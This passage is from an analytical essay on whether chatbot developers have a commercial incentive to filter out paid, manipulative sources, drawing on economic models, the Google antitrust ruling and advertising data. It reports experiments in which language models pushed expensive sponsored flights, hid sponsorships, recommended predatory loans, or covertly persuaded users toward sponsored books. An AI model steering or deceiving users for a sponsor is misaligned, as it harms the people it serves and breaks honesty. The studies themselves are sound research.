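The scheme also needs versions of a page from before and after the edit. A new page has no earlier version, so it can receive no credit, only the suspicion penalty. Xu and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new, but an agency that writes a ranking of liver tablets for a client is publishing a new page.

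Checking claims against other websites, an alternative to comparing versions, is vulnerable because a publisher can create those websites too. When the simulated publisher added a page supporting its own fabricated claims, the checker missed many of them. Comparing versions avoids this problem but does not test truth, so an old falsehood can earn credit if the rewrite makes it more prominent. Xu and colleagues leave paid placement to future work.

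### Where the motive is missing

Neither model can show whether a developer has enough reason to defend against manipulated sources. Hu takes the strength of the defence as given and suggests studying strategic platforms in later research. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer wants to suppress manipulation and that its interests are the same as its users'. Neither model includes subscriptions or advertising revenue.

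Suppose the developer gains only a third as much from suppressing manipulation as Xu and colleagues assume, because few users notice it, but loses just as much from false positives. With the same numbers as before, B in their formula falls from 0.3 to 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, the developer's best defense strength then falls from 0.2 to zero.

### Search engines that sell advertisements

Economists were studying profit-seeking search engines long before chatbots could search. In *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, Berman and Katona (2013) model a monopoly search engine that shows one unpaid (organic) link and one sponsored link, which it auctions. Two websites compete for both links. Each site has either high or low quality, but the search engine can only estimate which. A site can spend money on search engine optimization (SEO) to raise its estimated quality, and the model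 covers only SEO that doesn't improve the page itself. Users discover a site's quality when they click, and they try the other link if the first one disappoints them.

Without sponsored links, search engine optimization helps users if the better sites earn more from each customer, because those sites can outspend the worse ones on it. It harms users if low-quality sites earn more, as successful spammers do.

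Sponsored links change this if clicking takes users little effort and both sites can afford to advertise. A low-quality site gains nothing from the organic link when it has a better rival, since disappointed users move on and find the rival's advertisement. The high-quality site will get the customers either way, but with the organic link it does not have to pay for them. So only the better site invests in SEO, and users are more likely to find it at once.

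The search engine earns less as a result. In one example with invented values, the minimum price of a sponsored click is $1, and SEO raises the better site's chance of winning the organic link from 87.5% to 92%. The search engine earns the dollar only when the worse site holds the organic link, so its average income from such a search falls from 12.5 cents to 8 cents.

Berman and Katona conclude that search engines fight SEO more to protect their advertising revenue than to protect the quality of their results. In their model, more effective SEO raises that revenue only when it makes the organic link worse. A search engine following this incentive would fight manipulation that helps users while tolerating manipulation that harms them.

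That conclusion is too strong for real companies, because the model covers a single search and leaves out any long-term damage to the search engine's reputation, as Berman and Katona acknowledge. The claim that SEO can help users is also a poor fit for liver tablets, because it holds only if buyers recognise low quality as soon as they click and then keep looking. If they cannot, the low-quality maker has a strong incentive to pay for a good position.

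The revenue motive fits chatbots better, since paid placements can replace advertisements there too. A developer has this motive even if users never notice the placements, but mainly for questions on which it sells advertising.

### When good results cost money

Good results can also compete with advertisements. Taylor (2013), in *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, finds that search engines may choose low quality even when high quality costs them nothing. An earlier version, a chapter of Taylor's thesis, *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*, contains the full reasoning. In the model, two search engines each show one organic link and one advertisement, and earn money only when users click the advertisement. Users know how good the links are, and visiting a search engine and clicking a link each take a little time and effort.

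Suppose the advertisement and each search engine's organic link satisfy 60% of users. If users divide evenly between the two search engines and click the advertisement first, each search engine gets an advertisement click from half of all users. One of them could attract everybody by making its organic link slightly better, but users would then click that link first, and only the 40% it didn't satisfy would click the advertisement. The search engine would earn less by improving its link, so both may stay at 60%.

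Competition can also produce much better results. If visiting a second search engine is troublesome, users tend to stay at the first and click the advertisement, so each search engine competes to be visited first. Suppose the best available technology would satisfy 90% of users. If visiting a search engine takes users as much effort as clicking a link, both search engines can settle at 90%. If a visit takes only a quarter as much effort as a click, they can settle at 75% instead. Any search engine that went higher would attract users who tried its organic link and then left for its rival's without clicking an advertisement. Making it easier to switch can therefore lower quality, contrary to the usual expectation.

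Taylor finds that a search engine with no rivals chooses low quality, because its users have no alternative. Loyal users have a similar but weaker effect, because they reduce the competition each search engine faces.

Taylor's argument applies only loosely to manipulated sources, because it depends on users remaining unsatisfied and clicking an advertisement. A confident recommendation of the wrong liver tablets may satisfy a user as well as a sound one, in which case the developer gains no advertising clicks by leaving the manipulation in place. Under Taylor's argument, a developer that sells advertisements has a reason to make its answers less complete, but no particular reason to let agencies decide what those answers recommend.

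*Search Engines* (White, 2013) studies a monopoly that faces the same conflict between good organic results and advertising income. In its model, the company sets quality to suit its marginal users, those close to not using it at all, although society would be better off if it considered all users. A chatbot's marginal users might be programmers choosing between two coding assistants, who care little about product rankings. Users who depend on the chatbot for health advice might have no intention of leaving, and so have less influence on its quality.

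A company's incentives depend heavily on whether it still earns money from users it has served badly. According to *User Satisfaction in Competitive Sponsored Search*, competing search engines can end up with largely random results if they earn even a little from dissatisfied users, although this also depends on how users choose between them. In the worst cases, the benefit to society is divided by the square root of the number of web pages, so with 10,000 pages it would be a hundredth of what it could have been. *In Google We Trust?* (Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, 2013) examines how advertising on publishers' own sites affects a search engine's incentive to distort its organic results.

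### Chatbots with advertisements or subscriptions

A more recent paper, *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), models chatbots directly and examines when they should include an advertisement in an answer. In the model, an advertisement brings in money immediately, but seeing many makes users more likely to leave. Answers without advertisements earn nothing at first, but they encourage users to stay, and users who have enough good experiences eventually subscribe.

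The most profitable policy is to show an advertisement only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. Competition favours answers without advertisements, since users can switch to another chatbot. In simulations, showing many advertisements raised income at first but left the chatbot with fewer users and subscribers later. Removing the advertisements afterwards did not fully make up the loss.

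A developer could apply the same rule to source defence, which Zhang and colleagues do not model, and pay for a defence whenever the users it keeps are worth more than it costs. But while users can see an advertisement and dislike it, a paid ranking they don't notice makes them no more likely to leave. Keeping users therefore gives the developer no reason to remove that ranking, however many rival chatbots there are.

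Subscriptions do not necessarily give developers an incentive to defend against manipulated sources. In the basic version of the model, subscribers never leave, so the developer has no need to keep impressing them. Zhang and colleagues show that their main results still hold when subscribers can cancel. Subscribers also have no reason to cancel over manipulation they do not notice.

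## What the business of search and chatbot advertising shows

Google has fought web spam for more than 25 years, and for most of that time it has depended on income from the advertisements beside its search results. No other company has done both for longer. Several chatbot developers are now in a similar position, but with far less advertising income and more serious rivals.

### An early warning

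In 1998, when Google was still a research project at Stanford University, its founders Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described it in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Search was poor at the time, and they reported that only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in its top ten results for a search of its own name.

In an appendix, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. When they searched their own prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also pointed out that people need fewer advertisements when the search engine is better, a conflict that Taylor later modelled.

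In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected the market to punish only blatant bias. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold places in its results, which caused an uproar, and the search engine did not last. But they noted that a search engine could add a little to the scores of friendly companies, and users would find this very hard to detect. A paid ranking of liver tablets is hard to detect for much the same reason, although that bias comes from outside the company that develops the chatbot.

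### Google against the spammers

Google started selling search advertisements in 2000, and its contest with spammers grew with its revenue. In February 2011 it began to demote content farms, sites that mass-produced shallow articles to match common searches. Google said that this change, later known as Panda, noticeably affected almost 12% of searches in the United States. Many content farms carried advertisements supplied by Google, so Google lost some income by demoting them. In 2012, another change, called Penguin, demoted sites that broke Google's rules on links and keywords.

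The same month as Panda, the New York Times reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites had put the department store J. C. Penney at the top of results for searches such as "dresses" and "area rugs" for months. Google demoted the store within hours of acting on the newspaper's evidence, even though Penney had spent $2.46 million on Google search advertisements in a single month. The case counts against the simplest form of Brin and Page's warning, since Google punished an advertiser. But Google acted only after the newspaper presented its evidence, and by then the links had worked through the Christmas shopping season.

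Google had good commercial reasons to fight spam. People used Google for its results, and advertisers paid to reach those people. Free promotion also competed with the advertisements, as Berman and Katona's model shows. According to *United States of America v. Google LLC* (2024), the ruling in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia found Google to be an illegal monopolist, Google's advertising revenue from search rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Its gross margins on search and related services were between 76% and 82%, so when it lost a search, most of the lost revenue was profit.

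Good results helped Google win its users, and being the default search engine did a great deal to keep them. In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to browser makers, phone manufacturers and others, mainly to be the default. According to the court, this was nearly four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined. The court also found that Bing's results were about as good as Google's on desktop computers, yet Bing handled only about 6% of US searches.

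### What happened when Google made search worse

The ruling contains a rare measurement of what bad results cost a search engine. In a 2020 study, Google deliberately degraded parts of its ranking system for about three months. The court concluded in paragraph 134, on page 48, that a significant drop in quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. People often cite the study as proof of a stronger claim, that Google could lower the quality of search without losing revenue.

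Google measures search quality with a score called IS, which relies on human raters. The experiment tested a drop of one IS point, and Google's global search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index entirely would lower the score by about half a point, so the court described the one-point drop as equivalent to losing twice the information on Wikipedia.

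This is a small share of revenue, but 0.66% to 0.99% of $146 billion is roughly $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. A company that stood to lose that much could afford a very large team to prevent it. Nayak also warned that the relationship might not stay linear and much worse results could drive away a lot more traffic.

Ryan Moulton, an engineer who had worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years and set up the experiments, objected publicly in May 2025. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, Moulton said that people attempt more tasks when search results are better, and that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones. Moulton also argued that quality scores and usage are both very noisy measures, so the correlation between them substantially understates the real effect. As far as Moulton knew, nobody had removed Wikipedia, and the comparison was only meant to give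 people a feel for the score.

Moulton found it absurd that a court would use experiments run to improve the product as evidence that Google had no incentive to improve it. As a Google employee, Moulton had an interest in saying so. Moulton also knew about users' behaviour but not about revenue, because Google keeps revenue figures from its search staff. Still, the objection and the court's finding are compatible. People searched less and revenue fell by up to 1%, and the disagreement is about whether a 1% fall is large.

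Three months may also be too short to show the full loss. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an extreme case in which a bug in a Bing experiment gave some users very poor results. Their number of searches rose by more than 10% and revenue from them by more than 30%, because they had to search again and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Microsoft did not treat these increases as a reason to keep the bug, because users treated this way would eventually leave. Moulton recommended a paper showing that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions.

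The value of source defence depends as much on how far it improves quality as on the revenue lost per point of quality. Suppose that filtering out paid rankings raised Google's quality score by one hundredth of a point, an invented figure. If revenue changes in proportion, the filter would be worth about $10 million to $14 million a year to Google, enough to pay for a respectable team. But the score would rise only if raters recognised that the results had improved. If a polished ranking of liver tablets looks helpful to them, removing it would leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

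### From a monopolist to companies with rivals

Google had about 90% of US searches in 2020, so most users who disliked the degraded results probably searched less instead of switching to another search engine. Chatbot users can either use the chatbot less or switch to a competitor, so a visible drop in quality would probably hurt a chatbot developer more than it hurt Google.

Competition did lead Google to make search faster, although the court quotes a statement that Google considers users' needs when it changes search, but not whether they will go to a specific rival. In 2017, Google found that Bing showed its first result sooner 98% of the time for certain popular searches, by about 300 milliseconds. Google responded with Project Folly, a programme that succeeded in reducing delays. Unlike paid articles that pass for independent advice, delays are easy to measure and noticeable to users.

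OpenAI reacted to competition on a larger scale. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, it issued a "code red" on 2 December 2025 that directed resources towards improving ChatGPT's core functions and postponed advertising. News reports at the time linked the order to the success of Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI announced its advertising plans six weeks later, but the delay shows that a developer with strong rivals can put quality ahead of new revenue, at least briefly. Such an order does not guarantee better defences against manipulated sources, because a company worried about losing users to Gemini will start with whatever makes users prefer Gemini.

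### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced tests of advertisements with American adults who use the free version or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions and business accounts would have no advertisements. OpenAI promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue and said it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

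OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

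OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so advertising accounts for roughly 4% to 6% of it. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes that quarter's growth to demand for newer models and business products. But total revenue then stayed flat for two months and fell nearly 20% short of the company's projections for the quarter, which gives OpenAI a reason to sell more advertisements.

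On these figures, a typical free user also brings in little revenue. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is about $1.70 each, before costs, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The earlier worked example assumed a margin of $20 per user, and in it a perfect defence would retain 20,000 of 100 million users. With ChatGPT's number of users, the same invented percentages give 240,000 users, who at $1.70 each would bring in only about $400,000 a year. A developer that looked only at this income would have little reason to protect its free users from manipulated sources, and more reason to protect its subscribers. In practice, many of the same defences probably benefit both groups.

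Google depends far more on advertising. Its search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). That is more than 80 times what ChatGPT's advertisements would earn in a quarter at their Cyber Monday pace. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, earns less than ordinary search, and Google named this as one reason for its slower growth (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 12.6% on 29 October, a loss of nearly $500 billion in market value. Google is now extending advertisements in AI Mode beyond the United States (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). Investors saw the gap in advertising income at once, but a quarterly report would not show them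 a rise in manipulated sources.

Perplexity, a smaller company whose chatbot specialises in web search, instead began phasing out advertisements at the end of 2025, after introducing them in 2024. TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) says that the company feared losing users' trust and cites executives who spoke of "delivering accuracy". Trust may not have been the only reason. According to EMARKETER, Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while it was struggling to make money from AI search, and most of its revenue came from subscriptions anyway. The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026) reports that Perplexity plans to pay for its free version through partnerships with device makers. Google's experience suggests that a place on people's devices can keep users loyal for reasons other than the quality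 of the answers.

Anthropic sells no advertisements. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promises that Claude's users will not see sponsored links or answers influenced by advertisers, and says that its revenue comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It argues that even separate, labelled advertisements would tempt it to maximise the time people spend with Claude, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced. It says that it may change this policy and promises to explain why if it does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026 and that its filing contains no advertising model.

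Anthropic says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" when someone asks for a restaurant or compares mortgages. Anthropic avoids one conflict of interest by not running advertisements, but Claude can still retrieve a ranking that companies paid to appear in and repeat it. Protecting the user then depends on whether Anthropic's customers give the company enough reason to filter out such pages.

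Companies and users also differ on how much advertising affects trust. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" after six weeks of tests, but gave no figures. The claim appears in an update to *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its launch announcement.

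### Why advertising income could strengthen source defence

A chatbot developer that sells advertisements has the same motive as the search engine in Berman and Katona's model to discourage promotion it isn't paid for. Suppose a maker of office chairs would earn an extra $100,000 a year if a chatbot recommended its chairs, and an agency can arrange this for $20,000. The maker will pay the developer no more than about $20,000 for advertisements that bring the same sales. If better defences against manipulated sources double the agency's price, the maker will pay up to $40,000, so the developer could earn an extra $20,000 from this one customer.

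This motive may be growing at OpenAI. By October it was auctioning its advertising space, using a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A company has a reason to bid less in an auction if it can get into the answer more cheaply through an agency.

OpenAI's advertising test excluded health topics, so the company loses no advertising revenue to a paid ranking of liver tablets. The financial reason to remove such rankings is therefore weakest on some of the subjects where bad advice can do the most harm.

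Paid articles and advertisements are also imperfect substitutes, because a paid article is valuable for looking independent, which a labelled advertisement does not. Some makers would pay for both, since an advertisement may persuade more people when the answer above it already recommends the brand. Paid articles make advertisements more valuable to those makers, so a developer that removed the articles could lose revenue.

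### Why it could weaken source defence

Advertising also gives a developer a reason to tolerate commercial bias. Companies that hire GEO agencies may be, or become, advertisers themselves, and strict penalties could annoy them. OpenAI is courting small businesses and new brands, and Beijing Youth Daily found many of the GEO trade's keenest customers among such companies. Google's treatment of J. C. Penney shows that a dominant company can risk penalising a big advertiser, but one still building its advertising business may be more cautious.

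A more subtle reason is that paid articles can turn a conversation toward shopping, which benefits a developer that sells advertisements. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisements would explore causes such as stress or the bedroom environment, while one with advertisements has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Similarly, if a chatbot answers a question about working comfortably at home with a ranking of chairs retrieved from a paid article, the topic becomes shopping. OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, and a developer that does this can benefit just by leaving the ranking alone.

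OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. OpenAI's promise, even if kept, does not cover the budget for filtering sources. Google's separation between search and advertising has the same limit. Moulton describes it as strict enough that search staff never see revenue figures, so engineers cannot adjust rankings to please advertisers. But senior managers, who decide how many people work on spam, can see both search and advertising.

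It is hard to tell from a company's behaviour which effect is stronger. For example, Google extended its spam policies to AI answers in May 2026, which would make sense whether it wanted to protect its users or its advertising revenue. ChatGPT's advertisements are spreading from country to country, which allows a better test. Researchers could count manipulated sources in each country before and after advertisements arrived, both for office chairs and for liver tablets, a health subject without advertisements. If manipulated sources became rarer for chairs but not for tablets, advertising revenue would be a likely cause. The test would fail if OpenAI filters sources the same way everywhere, because all the countries would then change together.

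### How models treat sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether language models themselves favor the user when the company's interests differ. They had 23 models from seven families act as a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, giving priority to airlines that paid the booking company a commission. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the results, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

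In the main test, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rates varied widely among some of the best-known models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
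| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthier. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users with privileged occupations and 48.6% of those with disadvantaged ones.

In other tests, when someone asked to buy from a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 always did. Models rarely made false claims, but some described the sponsored option more favourably or left out prices that made it look bad. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured users more than most models did in the main test, failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. GPT-5.1 also recommended a harmful service, such as a predatory loan, in 71% of the relevant trials.

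These tests resemble a travel company's own booking assistant more than ChatGPT, where OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of the answer. The results suggest that this separation matters, because many models will promote a sponsor after only a hint. They also give less reason to expect that a capable model will protect users by itself. However, developers have released newer models since, and the spread from 28% to 83% suggests that training can make a large difference.

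Wu and colleagues tested how models handle promotion requested by their operator, rather than how they filter sources. Their models had information about which airlines were sponsors. A chatbot that retrieves a paid ranking of liver tablets usually has no information about the sponsorship, so it could repeat the ranking even if it always put users' interests ahead of a known sponsor's.

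## Experiments on whether users notice and penalise bad sources

A developer loses business over a manipulated source only if a user notices that the advice was bad, blames the chatbot for it, trusts the chatbot less, and then uses it less or leaves. Experiments can test in a single sitting whether users notice bad advice and lose trust, but it may take months to see whether anyone leaves.

### Who notices a promoted book

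Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who often read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing without influence would pick one about 20% of the time. They ran two experiments and registered their predictions in advance.

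The first experiment had 1,209 participants in three groups. One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The second experiment, with 803 participants, used the persuading chatbot again. Half the participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while the other half used a chatbot instructed to hide what it was doing.

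| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores across the group.

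The persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with the search page. Only 22.3% of its users said they had noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. Those who noticed usually named the right books, so the difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were similar for all five models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

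The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they added caveats to its rivals. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and more perfunctory descriptions of rivals, although the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally. Paid rankings can similarly steer readers by leaving out better rivals.

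These chatbots were following their operator's instructions, whereas a manipulated web page can influence the answer only through retrieval. Qiu and Mei argue in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) that paid advertising, a platform's promotion of its own products and manipulation by outsiders produce similar observable effects. If so, users would find a slanted answer about equally hard to spot whatever its cause.

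A chatbot that only copies the order of a paid ranking resembles the neutral chatbot, which did not influence people's choices significantly more than the search page did. The 61.2% figure is a better guide to what happens if the chatbot also adopts the article's enthusiasm. The scores imply that only about one in ten users of the search page or the neutral chatbot suspected any bias, and their guesses about which books were favoured were close to chance.

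### What citations do to trust

Links to sources should make manipulation easier to notice. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links affect trust in a sample of 4,927 people that broadly matched US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. In March and April 2024, participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

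One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same answers with them. References raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points. For three of seven questions, chosen at random for each person, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in those answers was 0.021 points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there did not significantly lower their trust either.

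Bad sources were easier to spot in the test than in real life, because a broken link is a plainer sign of trouble than a paid article that opens normally and says what the chatbot reported. But participants had little reason to check the answers, since nothing in the test depended on them. Li and Aral accept that product searches may give different results. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to signal how reliable a chatbot's answers are, notes that much of this research uses general-knowledge questions instead of people's own concerns.

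In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots that could search the web, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models. Answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In the researchers' statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Either coefficient means that an answer with a lead of one standardised unit has about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched rival. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, perhaps because voters did not notice them or because there were too few to measure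 an effect.

Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Anyone can publish on blogs and social media, including an agency working for a tablet maker. These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about the answers. But a developer that trained its chatbot to win such votes could end up adding citations without checking them.

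A smaller study, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. The researchers watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. A buyer who tries to check a paid ranking this way may therefore end up reading the same ranking again. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), AI search cites significantly fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search.

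Li and Aral found that colouring passages of an answer to show how well other web pages supported them lowered users' trust by 0.157 points compared with leaving the answer plain. When the colouring marked only the doubtful passages, trust was 0.338 points lower than when it marked well-supported passages too. This gives developers a reason not to flag weak sources, because doing so may make their chatbot look less trustworthy than a rival that flags nothing.

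Participants also rated their trust in an answer 0.213 points lower when a note said few users had found it helpful than when the note said most had. This effect was more than twice that of adding references, and it gives some support to Forethought's proposal for published rankings of chatbots. However, the percentages in the notes were random, so participants reacted to them without knowing whether the answers deserved them.

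### How often people open the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, but the gap in clicks on ordinary results persisted after the researchers controlled for differences between people and types of query.

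ChatGPT users also rarely visit other websites from it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed browsing records from US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% made no such visit during the ten months.

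Many ChatGPT answers contain no links, so people may not have ignored links in the other 94.6% of sessions. Similarweb, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, estimated that 6.8% of ChatGPT answers on US desktops included citations in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The share was 22.6% for travel questions. The two sets of figures cannot show how often people open a link when they see one, because they come from different years and one counts sessions while the other counts answers.

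In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked just 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and directly observed how often they clicked the references. The task should have encouraged checking, but even the highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was only about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for some chatbots with less accurate references.

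People may overestimate how much they check sources. Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms* describes research in which 34% of respondents said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview. This figure and the 1% measured by Chapekis and colleagues could both be true, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. But a developer that relied only on surveys could easily overestimate how closely its users examine sources.

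### Whom users blame

A user who realises that a chatbot gave bad advice could blame the chatbot, the website it drew on or the product's maker. Salvi and colleagues came close to testing which one users blame. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again.

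The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuading chatbot and by 3.2 points with the neutral one. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Learning about the promotion therefore made some people value their choice less, mainly after talking with a chatbot. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built through conversation may be unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive.

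That is a warning to developers, but most people who had kept their book still kept it. The decision of those who gave up the book does not show whether they would also have given up the chatbot. The researchers also told them which books were sponsored, and someone who has bought liver tablets because of a paid ranking is unlikely to be told about the payment so clearly.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students about an AI adviser that had deliberately argued for wrong answers. Students who had seen the correct answers knew that it was often wrong, but they did not identify the cause. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error (5.7) and intentional deception (5.9) almost equally as explanations. This may not matter to a developer if people stop relying on the chatbot anyway, but it matters more if they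 forgive its errors as honest mistakes.

### Whether trust falls with repeated bad advice

Most experiments on persuasion by AI involve one conversation, but Jones and colleagues gave each student five. The students first answered 30 questions on science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. The researchers then measured how many students adopted its answer in the fifth.

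The clearest results come from an experiment with 420 students. In each student's final conversation, the model argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Some students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, while others had received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the wrong answer.

| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
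|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, a model with a bad record lost most of its influence. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Each figure comes from only about 40 to 60 people.

Feedback had less effect when students were unsure of the answer. In an earlier experiment, students had little confidence about the final question, and 61% still followed a model they had just seen be wrong four times. Without feedback, 89% of a similar group followed the model that had always been wrong, and 90% followed the one that had always been right.

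Students could recognise some bad advice even before the model had a track record. In the first conversations of the two earlier experiments, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about these questions. But Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know. Feedback on dietary or financial advice can also be slow and hard to interpret.

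On this evidence, commercial pressure to defend against manipulated sources should be much weaker for liver tablets than for office chairs, because people who buy a chair soon find out whether it is any good. Business customers should also exert stronger pressure if they check a chatbot's answers against known facts, which gives them their own feedback.

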